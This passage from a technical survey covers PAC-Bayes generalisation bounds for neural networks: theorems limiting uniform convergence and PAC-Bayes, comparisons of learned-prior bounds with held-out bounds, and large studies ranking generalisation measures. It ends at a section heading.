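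The kl form of the PAC-Bayes bound limits the difference between training and true error in both directions, although PAC-Bayes bounds look one-sided. Nagarajan and Kolter show that two standard ways of removing the randomness from the bound inherit the problem. The margin argument of Neyshabur and colleagues gives a bound close to 100 per cent in the linear example. The other method, which adds the changes in training and true error that the noise causes, cannot give a bound below about 22 per cent. Nagarajan and Kolter suspect, but do not prove, that every other such method has the same weakness.

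The theorem does not cover bounds for randomised or compressed networks, but randomness alone does not give a useful bound in the linear example. Suppose the posterior adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.35 to each weight in w₂, which raises the true error to about 4 per cent. With D = 1,000n, even the oracle prior then gives a divergence of about 116 nats per training example, which is far too large. Setting w₂ to zero works much better, because the remaining classifier makes no errors and has very few weights. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that deep networks also combine a simple rule with meaningless fluctuations, and that compression, added noise or further optimisation may give good bounds by suppressing the fluctuations.

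### The reply from surrogates

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, accept the failure but argue that uniform convergence can still do part of the work. They compare the learned predictor h with a surrogate Q, which may be randomised, and split the gap:

R(h) − r(h) = [R(h) − R(Q)] + [R(Q) − r(Q)] + [r(Q) − r(h)].

Only the middle term needs uniform convergence, and only over the possible surrogates. The analyst can bound the other two terms on average over training sets, using any method that works for the problem.

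Their example resembles the linear one. The inputs are strings of bits, and each is labelled by whether at most half of its bits are 1. The opposite of an input is the same string with every bit flipped. The learner labels everything correctly except the opposites of its training inputs. A new input is very unlikely to be one of these, so the true error is tiny. Uniform convergence fails because the opposites form a training set that was just as likely to be drawn as the original, and the learner almost always mislabels every input in it.

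The surrogate discards the first k bits of each training input and redraws them at random for each prediction. This spreads the mistakes over so many inputs that the set of opposites rarely contains them. With 60,000 training inputs of 1,000 bits each, discarding 30 bits is enough for the theorem to bound the average gap at 0.3 percentage points.

This answers the claim that uniform convergence is useless here, but directly counting the opposites gives a far smaller limit with less effort. Negrea and colleagues warn that a badly chosen surrogate makes the argument circular. For example, if Q does not depend on the training data, the decomposition returns the original gap.

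Negrea and colleagues' other example is linear regression with more weights than observations, where the fitted model matches every noisy label exactly. The surrogate is the predictor that the same method would learn from labels without noise. Uniform convergence holds for these surrogates under conditions that Bartlett and colleagues introduced. Nobody has the noise-free labels in practice, so this surrogate can help explain generalisation but cannot be used to compute a guarantee. Negrea and colleagues do not construct a surrogate for a neural network.

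### An easy task with an unbounded divergence

A different objection concerns the KL divergence itself. It also covers randomised predictors, and surrogates do not overcome it. In *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework* (2020), Livni and Moran examined one of the simplest learning tasks. The inputs are whole numbers from 1 to N, and the label is −1 up to some threshold and +1 above it. The class of thresholds has VC dimension 1, and any learner that picks a threshold consistent with its examples needs fewer than 50 of them to reach an error below 25 per cent with 99 per cent confidence, however large N is.

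Once the learner and the number of examples n are fixed, the theorem applies to any limit B, however high. For each B there is a distribution of correctly labelled examples on which, for every prior, the divergence exceeds B or the true error exceeds 25 per cent with probability at least 1/16 over the training set. This includes priors chosen with full knowledge of the distribution. All three forms of the bound grow with the divergence, so none of them can show that the learner works on every such task.

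#### Why the divergence grows

The proof uses Ramsey theory, the study of regular patterns that must appear in any large enough structure. For any learner and a large enough N, there is a big set of positions on which the learner's output depends almost entirely on the labels and order of the training points. The hard distribution draws inputs uniformly from this set and puts the true threshold in the middle.

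A successful learner must predict −1 for most low positions and +1 for most high ones, so its probability of predicting +1 has to rise somewhere. On this set it can rise appreciably only at a training point, and at one of the n points the rise must be of order 1/n or more. If that point moves to another position between its neighbours, the order of the points stays the same, so the rise moves with it. The posterior therefore reveals where that training example lay, and no single prior can be close to the posteriors for all the example's possible positions. The divergence between posterior and prior grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of positions, divided by n² and smaller factors.

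The hard distribution has to be chosen after the learner, because no single distribution is hard for every learner. An analyst who knows the input distribution can pick 100 thresholds that divide the inputs into roughly equal shares. A learner that chooses only among these thresholds has a divergence of at most log 100, or about 4.6 nats, from a uniform prior over them.

#### How large the numbers have to be

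The theorem needs an enormous N because the size of the regular set comes from taking the logarithm of N once for each training example. With 50 examples, N has to be a tower of more than 50 exponentials. Livni and Moran call this perhaps the biggest caveat. Their result does not rule out a PAC-Bayes guarantee that needs only about log\*(N) examples, where log\*(N) is the number of times one must take logarithms to get from N to 1. For N = 2^65,536, log\*(N) is 5 with logarithms to base 2.

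Numbers in a computer are far smaller. If inputs have 32 bits, a uniform prior over all 2^32 thresholds gives a divergence of 22.2 nats for any single threshold. With 1,000 examples, no training errors and δ = 0.05, kl inversion gives an error bound of 2.9 per cent. The theorem limits the framework in principle but gives little reason to expect vacuous bounds for networks with finite precision.

According to the NeurIPS 2020 meta-review of *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework*, reviewers also objected that the paper used a PAC-Bayes bound that was far from the tightest. Livni and Moran replied that even Seeger's bound can fail.

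### Priors that depend on a larger sample

The theorem assumes a prior fixed before the training set is drawn. *PAC-Bayes, MAC-Bayes and Conditional Mutual Information* (Grünwald, Steinke and Zakynthinou, 2021) relaxes this assumption with an idea from VC theory. It pairs each of the n training examples with an example from a second, hypothetical sample, called the ghost sample. The prior may depend on all n pairs, but not on which member of each pair was used for training.

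The proof still holds after this change because, given the pairs, a coin toss decides which member of each pair belongs to the training set. For a predictor drawn from the prior, the difference between its errors on the two samples therefore still averages zero. An ordinary data-dependent prior would not ensure this.

This solves the problem for thresholds. If a learner always puts its threshold at a training point, its divergence from a uniform prior over the 2n points in the pairs is log(2n), or 7.6 nats for 1,000 examples, whatever the value of N. Grünwald and colleagues extend this to any class with VC dimension d by showing that a suitably constructed learner with the lowest possible training error has a divergence of at most d·log(2n), which recovers the classical VC bounds.

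Such a prior also guarantees a finite divergence, which a prior learned on half the data does not. Once the pairs are known, there are only 2ⁿ possible training sets, so a deterministic algorithm has at most 2ⁿ possible outputs and a divergence of at most n·log 2. The average divergence under the best prior of this type is the conditional mutual information, which Steinke and Zakynthinou introduced in 2020.

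A finite divergence can still be too large to give a useful bound. When a class's VC dimension d exceeds the number of examples n, as is usual for large networks, d·log(2n) is larger than n·log 2 and therefore useless. The constants are also large. In the threshold example, the theorem limits the average gap to about 55 percentage points with 1,000 examples and about 7 with 10,000. The reply shows that PAC-Bayes can handle every class that VC theory can, but VC theory never gave good bounds for networks.

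### Tightness for every task and every algorithm

The most general claim comes from Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*. They ask whether any formula that uses only the training set and the learned predictor, with or without a KL divergence, can come close to the true error for all tasks and all learning algorithms. They call such a bound uniformly tight.

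The argument that no bound of this kind can be tight for every task applies to overparameterised settings. Here, a class of predictors and a collection of tasks are overparameterised if no algorithm reliably reaches a low error on a task drawn at random from the collection. This is usually the case when the VC dimension is much larger than the number of examples.

The main theorem takes d inputs that the class can label in all 2^d ways, draws one labelling at random as the truth, and draws n ≤ d/2 training examples from the d inputs. For large d, any formula must then fail in at least one of two ways:

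- It misses the true error of a learner that happens to favour the correct labelling by (d − n)/(4d) or more, with probability above ½.
- It misses the true error of a learner chosen at random from all those that fit their training data perfectly, by about as much and with probability of about ½ or more.

When n = d/2, the miss is 12.5 percentage points, because both learners produce the same combinations of training set and predictor with the same probabilities. In one case the predictor is the truth and has no errors, while in the other it is a random guess on the unseen inputs, which are at least half of the total, so its error is typically 25 per cent or more. A formula that depends only on the training set and the predictor gives the same number in both cases, and no number is less than 12.5 points from both errors.

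#### When the formula may depend on the algorithm

Gastpar and colleagues prove that even a bound that takes into account which algorithm produced the predictor cannot be tight for every task if that algorithm learns well. Suppose that the tasks fall into two groups whose training sets are often indistinguishable, and that no algorithm can reliably get below an error of α across all of them. If an algorithm reaches an error of ε on one group, any estimate of its error must sometimes be wrong by (α − ε)/2 or more. The probability of this depends on how much the groups' training sets overlap.

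Parity tasks are one example, in which the label records whether the number of 1s in some fixed subset of the input bits is odd or even. Two different parity rules disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so a learner that outputs a parity rule has an error of either 0 or 50 per cent. With fewer examples than input bits, more than one rule always fits the data. Gastpar and colleagues consider deterministic learners that prefer a certain subset of the rules. They prove that when such a learner has at least six examples, no formula can estimate its true error to within 25 percentage points with a probability of 68 per cent on every task. They add that some networks trained by stochastic gradient descent can learn suitable subsets of the parity rules, so the theorem applies to some neural networks.

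#### The 2017 MNIST bound as an example

Gastpar and colleagues apply both theorems to the non-vacuous bound that Dziugaite and Roy computed for MNIST. Because that bound comes with no stated assumptions about tasks or algorithms, they conclude that, with any fixed list of priors, it is loose for roughly half of all algorithm-task pairs. For any algorithm that can learn a suitable group of tasks, the bound is also loose on many other tasks. They attribute the bound's success on MNIST to an unstated assumption, for example that training on such data finds a flat minimum close to the starting weights. They recommend stating the assumptions behind every new bound.

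The figure of one half is less serious than it sounds, because it comes from an average over all possible labellings, nearly all of which look like random noise. The theorem does not establish how often the bound is loose on tasks such as telling low digits from high ones, and Gastpar and colleagues acknowledge that it does not show any particular bound to be loose for any particular pair. They also concede that one could reasonably regard uniform tightness as unimportant, since anyone can check how tight a bound is after computing it.

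#### Which algorithms allow tight bounds

In *Which Algorithms Have Tight Generalization Bounds?* (2025), Gastpar and the same three colleagues consider a chosen family of tasks instead of every task. They call an algorithm estimable on average if, for a task drawn at random from the family, some function of the training set comes within ε of the algorithm's true error with probability at least 1 − δ. They show that certain preferences make an algorithm unstable and rule out a tight bound for it, and that algorithms whose loss is sufficiently stable do have tight bounds.

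They also give a simple criterion, the conditional variance of the algorithm's loss. The parity tasks suggest why this variance matters. If the training set leaves the error equally likely to be 0 or 50 per cent, the best guess, 25 per cent, is always wrong by 25 points. If the error is nearly the same on every task that could have produced the training set, a good estimate exists. Whether a tight bound is possible for a network therefore depends on the family of tasks, and nobody knows how to describe the family that includes photographs or handwritten digits.

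### What remains possible

The existing tight bounds do not conflict with any of these theorems. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues' bound of 2.79 per cent on MNIST applies to a randomised network, which Nagarajan and Kolter's result does not cover. Its prior was learned from half the training data, while Livni and Moran's theorem assumes a prior fixed in advance. Splitting the data also allows a tight bound for the threshold task. A learner can choose its threshold from 500 examples and use it as both prior and posterior on another 500. The divergence is then zero, and if the threshold makes no errors on the second 500, the true error is at most 0.6 per cent with 95 per cent confidence.

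Researchers can also still use a data-free prior, as long as nobody expects it to suit every task. Choosing a prior already means assuming that training will end in a region to which the prior gives enough probability, which is the kind of assumption Gastpar and colleagues want researchers to state. But this assumption is about weights, and it is hard to translate into one about images and labels that someone could check before training.

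The theorems rule out a complexity measure that needs only the network and its training data and is accurate on every task. They do not determine how low a bound with a data-free prior could go on a particular task. For ten-class MNIST, the lowest such bound described so far is about 11 per cent, and the theorems leave open whether a better prior could lower it.

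## Whether a tight bound explains generalisation or only tests for it

The tightest bounds described so far use priors learned from part of the training data, but a simpler use of the same data can give a tighter bound. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues learned a prior from 30,000 MNIST images and used the other 30,000 to compute a bound of 2.79 per cent. They could instead have trained the network on the first half only and counted its errors on the second. Because the second half would have played no part in choosing the network, a standard inequality for averages would give a guarantee without any KL divergence. Picard-Weibel and colleagues put this held-out bound at 2.24 per cent.

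A held-out bound certifies that a network generalises but does not explain why. Lotfi and colleagues argued in 2022 that a PAC-Bayes bound with a learned prior may do no more. Such a bound covers only the step from prior to posterior, so it leaves the learning that produced the prior unexplained. If the bound is not much lower than a held-out bound on the prior, it shows only that the prior already had a low error on new data. Lotfi and colleagues nevertheless used learned priors to get their own lowest bounds. Dziugaite and colleagues had defended learned priors two years earlier, arguing that they can help to show how generalisation depends on the data, whereas a held-out bound shows only that it has occurred.

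### The comparison with held-out bounds

Picard-Weibel and colleagues made the comparison for 14 published results, eight from Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues and six from *Learning PAC-Bayes Priors for Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2021), a follow-up by some of the same researchers. The held-out bound was lower in 13 of the 14 cases. The table gives six of them, in per cent. The CIFAR-10 bounds come from whichever training objective gave the tightest bound, so the 15-layer bound is lower than the figure given earlier.

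| Data and network | Data used for the prior | Held-out bound | PAC-Bayes bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 50% | 2.24 | 2.79 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 50% | 1.20 | 1.55 |
| CIFAR-10, 9 layers | 50% | 25.8 | 29.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers | 70% | 15.6 | 16.7 |
| Spambase (tabular data) | 50% | 9.4 | 14.0 |
| Electricity (tabular data) | 50% | 22.9 | 22.3 |

Picard-Weibel and colleagues reconstructed these held-out bounds, using the published test error at the prior's centre in place of the error on the remaining training examples. They also assumed 30,000 and 18,000 remaining examples for CIFAR-10, but Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues had 25,000 and 15,000. Correcting these counts raises the held-out bounds by less than a tenth of a percentage point and does not change any of the results.

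Part of the difference comes from a logarithmic term that does not depend on what the network learns. Even if the posterior equals the prior, the kl form contains log(2√n/δ), whereas a held-out bound contains only log(1/δ). With 30,000 examples and δ = 0.035, this increases the term from 3.4 to 9.2 nats, enough to raise the bound for the fully connected MNIST network from 2.24 to about 2.4 per cent.

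A posterior that learns more from the remaining data does not necessarily have a tighter bound than its prior. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues trained a nine-layer network with a weaker divergence penalty, and it was more accurate than its prior. But its PAC-Bayes bound was 37.3 per cent, far above the prior's held-out bound of about 26 per cent.

### Why only training errors under the prior matter

Picard-Weibel and colleagues also make a theoretical argument that applies to data-free priors too. In most PAC-Bayes bounds, including the three forms given earlier, the posterior appears only through its average training error and its divergence from the prior. The posterior that minimises such a bound therefore rescales the prior weights of predictors with the same training error by the same factor.

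For example, suppose that two predictors both have a training error of 2 per cent and a prior probability of 0.1, and that a posterior gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2. Giving each of them 0.4 leaves the average training error unchanged but lowers their contribution to the divergence from 1.21 to 1.11 nats. The same step works for any group of predictors with equal training errors. An analyst could therefore work out the best possible bound from a histogram of training errors under the prior, without knowing anything else about the predictors. In Catoni's form, this best bound is

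−λ·log(average of exp(−r(h)/λ) over P) − λ·log δ + 1/(8nλ).

Two data sets with the same histogram therefore have the same best bound, even if one has real labels and the other has random ones. A low bound on real data is possible only if the prior already favours predictors that fit the real labels. Picard-Weibel and colleagues conclude that the prior cannot be merely a numerical device, although some accounts of PAC-Bayes suggest that it is.

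The average of the histogram does not predict the bound well. A prior concentrated on a single predictor with a training error of 10 per cent has a better average than the prior in the earlier two-predictor example, but it gives a bound of 15.5 per cent rather than 6.2 per cent, because there is no better predictor for the posterior to concentrate on. The follow-up study found something similar in more than 600 training runs on a tenth of MNIST. Good priors led to good bounds, but so did some mediocre priors, and the prior's width had a large effect regardless of the prior's own test error.

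### How much prior mass a low bound needs

To find the mass that a given target requires, Picard-Weibel and colleagues make a generous simplification. Suppose that the prior gives a total probability m to predictors with training errors below r. Moving probability to predictors with lower training errors never worsens the best bound. They can therefore pretend that the good predictors make no errors at all and that every other predictor has an error of exactly r. If the bound misses the target even then, it also misses it for the real prior. With Catoni's form, the best bound in this idealised case is

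−λ·log(m + (1 − m)·exp(−r/λ)) − λ·log δ + 1/(8nλ).

When r is much larger than λ, the part with exp(−r/λ) is negligible, and the best choice of λ gives √((log(1/m) + log(1/δ))/(2n)). For a target of 1.5 per cent with 60,000 examples and δ = 0.035, log(1/m) can be at most 23.6 nats. This agrees with a numerical calculation by Picard-Weibel and colleagues, which gives a required mass of 5.3 × 10^(−11) on predictors with training errors below 1 per cent. They prove a weaker condition, that the prior must put a mass of more than 5.3 × 10^(−12) on predictors with training errors of at most about 1.65 per cent.

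These numbers look tiny, so the paper compares them with what an uninformed prior would achieve on MNIST. In the most favourable case, the prior sorts the digits perfectly into ten groups and only assigns the groups' labels at random. In the next case, it sorts the images into 20 clusters, each containing a single digit, and labels every cluster at random.

| What the prior does | Probability of a training error below 1.65% |
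|---|---|
| Labels each image at random | less than 10^(−50,000) |
| Labels 20 pure clusters at random | 1.9 × 10^(−20) |
| Names ten perfect groups at random | 2.8 × 10^(−7) |

Only the last of these priors meets the condition, and it already encodes almost everything about the task. With 100 clusters, the probability of an error below 1.5 per cent is less than 10^(−95).

The condition is much less strict for tighter bounds, as Picard-Weibel and colleagues acknowledge. For predictors with no training errors, the kl form reaches the same 1.5 per cent target with a divergence of about 897 nats, or a prior mass of about 10^(−390). The prior with 20 random clusters gives a perfect labelling a probability of 10^(−20), or 46 nats. Catoni's form then gives a bound of 2.0 per cent, which misses the target, but the kl form gives 0.09 per cent, and only 0.4 per cent with 100 clusters. The figure of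 5.3 × 10^(−12) is therefore due more to Catoni's form being loose near zero training error than to any general limit. Labelling each image at random still fails under every form of the bound, since 10^(−50,000) corresponds to about 115,000 nats.

### What data-free priors achieve in practice

The theorem concerns the best posterior, while most published bounds use a mean-field posterior. A loose bound could therefore result from the prior or from the mean-field posterior. To separate these causes, *Estimating optimal PAC-Bayes bounds with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (Ujváry, Flamich and colleagues, 2023) keeps a data-free Gaussian prior and samples from a Gibbs posterior, which is optimal for the form of bound it uses. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo uses gradients to move through the space of weights.

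For a small network on all ten MNIST digits, the estimated bound was 17.6 per cent for the sampled posterior and 20.7 per cent for the mean-field posterior. Their test errors were 6.9 and 12.0 per cent respectively. On the easier task of telling odd digits from even ones, sampling lowered the bound from 16.4 to 10.8 per cent. The improvement is worthwhile, but the ten-digit bound is still more than 10 percentage points above the test error. Most of that gap must come from the prior or the form of the bound. The estimates are not strict guarantees, because successive samples depend on one another. Under different assumptions about the sampler, the ten-digit bound ranged from 12.7 to 18.8 per cent.

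Because samples alone do not give the divergence, Ujváry and colleagues obtained it using a formula from statistical physics. Maurer, Mirzaei and Pontil (2025) centre their account of generalisation on the same formula in *Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime*. With β = 1/λ, the Gibbs posterior weights each predictor by exp(−β·r(h)). At β = 0 the posterior is the prior, and as β grows it concentrates on predictors that fit the training data. If the average training error is plotted against β, the divergence at any chosen β is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at the curve's height there, measured from 0 to that β.

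If the training error falls quickly while β is still small, the area is small and the bound is low. Random labels give a large area because only a few predictors fit them, and β has to be large before the posterior concentrates on those predictors. Maurer and colleagues trained networks on 8,000 MNIST images in two classes, using gradient descent with added noise to approximate the Gibbs posterior. With the true labels, the average training error fell from 50 to 17 per cent by β = 500 and to 10 per cent by β = 1,000. With random labels, it reached about 10 per cent only when β was near 64,000, so learning can be distinguished from memorising by how the training error falls as β increases, but hardly by its final value.

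Turning these curves into guarantees would require training steps of about 10^(−7) or smaller, which is impractical. Maurer and colleagues instead multiplied the areas by a factor chosen to make the random-label bound equal 50 per cent, the true error in that case. They then applied the same factor to the areas for the true labels. The factors were 0.77 for MNIST and 0.89 for CIFAR-10, so this lowered the bounds. The only theoretical support for the rescaling is a sketch for linear regression. The results predict an upper limit well but do not guarantee it.

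On the full ten-class task, the method gave a bound of 24.7 per cent for a fully connected network with a test error of 3.4 per cent, and 20.3 per cent for a convolutional network with a test error of 1.8 per cent. Inverting the kl bound for the fully connected network gives a divergence of about 14,000 nats. A bound of 1.5 per cent would require about 900 nats, so this data-free prior puts far too little mass on good networks, even when the posterior is close to the best one.

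### Why the divergence can fall as networks grow

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues found that the divergence did not grow with the size of the network on CIFAR-10, even though the formula for Gaussians adds a contribution from every weight. The table gives their results for two shares of data used to learn the prior, with the divergence in nats.

| Network | Error of prior, 50% | Divergence, 50% | Error of prior, 70% | Divergence, 70% |
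|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 layers, 6 million weights | 25.2% | 220 | 21.7% | 39 |
| 13 layers, 10 million weights | 19.1% | 105 | 15.9% | 23 |
| 15 layers, 13 million weights | 16.9% | 130 | 14.9% | 42 |

*Learning PAC-Bayes Priors for Probabilistic Neural Networks* reports that the divergence on MNIST showed no clear trend as the network grew from 16,100 to 2.4 million weights, staying between 0.00009 and 0.0002 nats per example.

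Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues suggest that training moves the weights a shorter distance when there are more of them. Picard-Weibel and colleagues offer an explanation based on training errors instead. The best posterior depends only on the histogram of these errors, so its divergence from the prior is in effect between two distributions over a single number, however many weights the network has. Larger networks generalise better from the first part of the data, which shifts the histogram towards low errors. Moving probability from worse to better predictors then gains less, so the best posterior stays closer to the prior.

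As a rough calculation, suppose that training errors under the prior follow a normal distribution with standard deviation τ. The Gibbs posterior then lowers the average training error by τ²/λ, and its divergence from the prior is τ²/(2λ²) nats. With λ = 0.005 and τ equal to 1 percentage point, the error falls by 2 points and the divergence is 2 nats. Halving τ reduces these to half a point and half a nat. In this case the divergence depends on how much the predictors differ in training error, not on their average error, so a learned prior whose predictors have similar training errors leads to a small divergence whatever the size of the network.

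Neither explanation fully accounts for the results. The prior improved again from 13 to 15 layers, but the divergence rose. The argument about histograms strictly applies only to the best posterior, and Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues used a mean-field one. It also assumes that larger networks generalise better from the first part of the data, which is what a theory of generalisation should explain.

With a data-free prior, extra weights can loosen the bound. If they make a typical random network worse at the task, the posterior has to move further from the prior. Picard-Weibel and colleagues give the example of very wide networks with standard random weights, whose outputs become insensitive to the input as layers are added. The prior then gives practically no probability to good classifiers.

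### What a prior can explain

Dziugaite and colleagues agree that anyone who only wants the lowest error bound should train on most of the data and test on the rest. But they want to understand stochastic gradient descent, and a learned prior helps by measuring how well the first part of the data predicts the final weights, which a held-out test does not measure. In one experiment, they gave the prior extra examples from the same source as the training data but withheld them from the network. The extra examples brought the prior closer to the final weights when it used little of the training data, but made almost no difference once it used 40 per cent.

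This finding is about the stability of training, and counting errors on held-out images would not have revealed it. But it covers only training after the prior is fixed, and the network may have done most of its learning by then, on the first 40 per cent of the data. Dziugaite and colleagues suggest that such bounds could support an explanation based on stability, but they do not develop one. Another advantage they mention is that the posterior learns from all the data, but the gain has been small in practice, since the posteriors with the tightest bounds hardly improve on their priors.

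The objection about held-out tests does not apply to data-free priors, such as those that favour networks with short descriptions. These priors use no training data, so a low bound cannot be a disguised test result. Picard-Weibel and colleagues accept this but credit the explanation to the idea of compression rather than to PAC-Bayes. That seems right about where the explanation comes from. The theorem requires good predictors to have enough prior mass, and a hypothesis about simplicity offers a reason why they do. PAC-Bayes still has a role, because it turns the hypothesis into a bound that could have been vacuous. For example, the compression bound of 58.2 per cent on CIFAR-10 suggests that this kind of simplicity accounts for only part of the network's success.

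The theorem also shows what the structure-aware methods described earlier can achieve. Rescaling a neuron does not change its network's training error, so treating all rescalings as one network leaves the histogram, and therefore the best possible bound, unchanged. The large improvements that Rouchouse and colleagues found come from bringing a Gaussian posterior closer to that best bound, as do those from aligning noise with the curvature of the loss. Such methods make a low divergence easier to find and compute, but they cannot make up for a poor prior. Ujváry and colleagues' main estimate is that a better posterior tightens the bound by only about 3 percentage points on ten-digit MNIST.

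Other kinds of structure change the prior itself, and can lower the best possible bound by moving prior mass towards good predictors. An architecture that gives the same output for every ordering of a set of points makes random networks more likely to classify such sets correctly, if the order is irrelevant. Starting from weights trained on ImageNet does the same for CIFAR-10.

The theorem does not cover bounds that use more than the average training error. If a bound also depends on how much the losses vary between examples, as in the excess-loss methods, two priors with the same histogram can give different results, depending on whether the predictors make their mistakes on the same images. Picard-Weibel and colleagues recommend developing such bounds, so that knowledge about why predictors generalise enters the bound directly instead of only through the prior.

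## Whether bounds follow the test error as networks, data and labels change

Defenders of vacuous bounds often argue that the size of a bound hardly matters. Crude constants in the proofs inflate it, but a bound that rises and falls with the test error could still show what controls generalisation. A low bound can fail to do this. When Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues weakened the divergence penalty, the test error fell but their bound rose. Bounds of 300 per cent for one network and 400 per cent for another might be more informative, if the second network reliably had the higher test error.

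### The random-label experiment

In the best-known test of this kind, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, 2016) trained standard networks on the same images twice, once with the true labels and once with random ones, keeping the architecture and training settings the same. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional network with 1.65 million weights fitted every training label in both cases. Its test error was 14 per cent with true labels and 90 per cent with random ones, the same as guessing. On ImageNet, a larger network fitted 95 per cent of about a million random labels from 1,000 classes.

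The generalisation gap was 14 points in one run and 90 in the other, and a quantity that is the same in both runs cannot explain the difference. This rules out the VC dimension, which depends only on the class of networks, and uniform stability, which limits how much replacing one training example can change the loss but does not depend on the labels. Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of predictors can fit random labels. These networks can fit them almost perfectly, so their Rademacher complexity is close to its maximum and gives a trivial bound.

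Zhang and colleagues did not test PAC-Bayes bounds. The KL divergence in these bounds can distinguish training on true labels from training on random ones because it depends on the weights that training reached. In Dziugaite and Roy's experiment, it was about 40 times larger with random labels. A bound of 500 per cent in both cases would be valid but would not distinguish them. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted all of them, and the test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. A good bound should also rise steadily with that share.

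### How to score a ranking

The networks that people train in practice differ much less than these two runs, so large studies check whether a measure puts many networks in the right order. A measure here can be a bound without its constants, or any other number that might predict the generalisation gap. Suppose that a researcher trains four networks and obtains these results:

| Network | Generalisation gap (points) | Measure |
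|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, narrow | 8 | 50 |
| 2 layers, wide | 7 | 60 |
| 4 layers, narrow | 4 | 20 |
| 4 layers, wide | 3 | 30 |

The network with the higher measure has the larger gap in four of the six possible pairs and the smaller gap in the other two. Kendall's rank correlation, τ, is the difference between these counts divided by the number of pairs, which here is (4 − 2)/6 ≈ 0.33. It ranges from −1, when the two orderings are opposite, to 1, when they match.

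The value is positive even though the measure always gets the effect of width wrong. One remedy is to calculate τ for one setting at a time, keeping the others fixed. This gives 1 for depth and −1 for width, and their average, called Ψ, is 0.

Another remedy is the sign error, the share of comparisons in which the measure and the gap move in opposite directions. The example contains four changes, each to a single setting, such as widening the two-layer network. The sign error is 0 for both changes in depth and 1 for both changes in width, so the average is 0.5 and the worst case is 1, which means that for at least one change the measure always moves in the opposite direction to the gap.

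### Two large comparisons

For *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Yiding Jiang and colleagues trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with three values for each of seven settings: depth, width, batch size, learning rate, dropout, optimiser and weight decay (a penalty on large weights). This gave 2,187 networks, and repeated runs and a second set of images brought the total to more than 10,000. They stopped training every network at the same loss, because differences in training loss could have predicted the gap between training and test error.

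The table shows results for six of their more than 40 measures. For comparison, the last row uses the true gap plus random noise with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points.

| Measure | τ | Ψ | Depth only | Width only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | −0.18 | −0.15 | −0.91 | −0.17 |
| Spectral-norm bound | −0.54 | −0.43 | −0.91 | −0.24 |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.93 | 0.18 |
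| PAC-Bayes | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.55 | −0.09 |
| Sharpness | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.82 | 0.19 |
| Sharpness relative to weight size | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.27 |
| True gap with random errors | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.36 |

The PAC-Bayes measure divides the size of the weights by the largest random noise that keeps the training error at or below 10 per cent. The first sharpness measure uses the most damaging change to the weights instead of random noise. The second scales that change to the size of each weight and leaves out the norm of the weights. This second measure predicted the effect of changing a single setting about as well as the yardstick did, but was much worse at comparing networks that differed in several settings. The spectral-norm bound ranked most pairs of networks in the wrong order.

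Jiang and colleagues found that leaving out the weight norm made little difference, so the success of these measures came mainly from noise tolerance. The scores are still modest. They calculated that a measure that ranked networks perfectly by depth and otherwise guessed would have a τ of 0.36, higher than the PAC-Bayes measure's, but a Ψ of only 0.11. The PAC-Bayes measure is also a simple formula, not one of the optimised bounds that gave low values on MNIST.

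*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) objected to judging measures by their average performance, arguing that a theory is only as strong as its weakest part. It compared 24 measures on more than 1.6 million pairs of networks trained on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, with only one setting differing in each pair. It excluded changes whose effect on the generalisation gap was too small to distinguish from random variation between runs. Every measure had a worst-case sign error of 1, meaning that for at least one change of setting, the measure always moved in the opposite direction to the gap.

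This standard is harsh, since a measure gets the worst score if it fails on just one of thousands of changes. On SVHN alone, some measures did well on 90 per cent of the changes. But many measures were wrong more often than right about changes in depth. One of the better PAC-Bayes measures predicted the effect of going from three layers to four but failed completely from four to five, and nearly all its failures were on CIFAR-10.

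The theorems of Gastpar and colleagues make some failures unavoidable in principle, but the failures here occurred on two ordinary collections of photographs.

### Small changes in training

A measure can follow the test error without affecting it. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of a support vector machine, a linear classifier that chooses the smallest weights that separate the training examples by a fixed margin. The size of those weights reflects how hard the data are to separate, so a bound based on it can be informative, but only because of how the algorithm chose the weights. Multiplying the weights by ten after training makes the bound ten times larger without changing any predictions.

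Zhang and Louis (2025) found in *Position* that ordinary changes in training can have a similar effect. They trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, on Fashion-MNIST. With stochastic gradient descent, the path norm started at about 100,000 for small training sets and fell as the sets grew. With Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, it fluctuated near 0.1. Reducing Adam's learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001 raised the path norm to between 100,000 and a million for small training sets, but the test error hardly changed.

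When training continued after the network had fitted all its training labels, several PAC-Bayes measures kept growing under Adam but stayed level under stochastic gradient descent, again with little change in test error.

Zhang and Louis measured this instability by taking pairs of runs whose test errors differed by at most one percentage point and calculating the factor by which each measure differed within a typical pair. The factor was 1.7 for the standard PAC-Bayes measure, 2.9 for the path norm and about 10²⁸ for the product of spectral norms, in which small differences multiply over dozens of layers. It was only 1.09 for a PAC-Bayes measure that scales the noise to the size of each weight, so their criticism applies much less to that version. The number of weights did not vary at all, but it is a poor guide to generalisation, so stability alone does not make a measure a good guide.

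They also built a more controlled test from networks whose normalisation layers cancel the scale of the weights. They proved that a certain schedule of rising learning rates makes the weights grow exponentially without changing the function the network computes at each step. On MNIST, the PAC-Bayes and path-norm measures rose by many orders of magnitude while the test error stayed near 10 per cent. Part of the rise in the PAC-Bayes measures may come from using one noise level for the whole network. The last layer was frozen, which may have kept the noise the network could tolerate from growing with the other weights.

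### Two numbers instead of one

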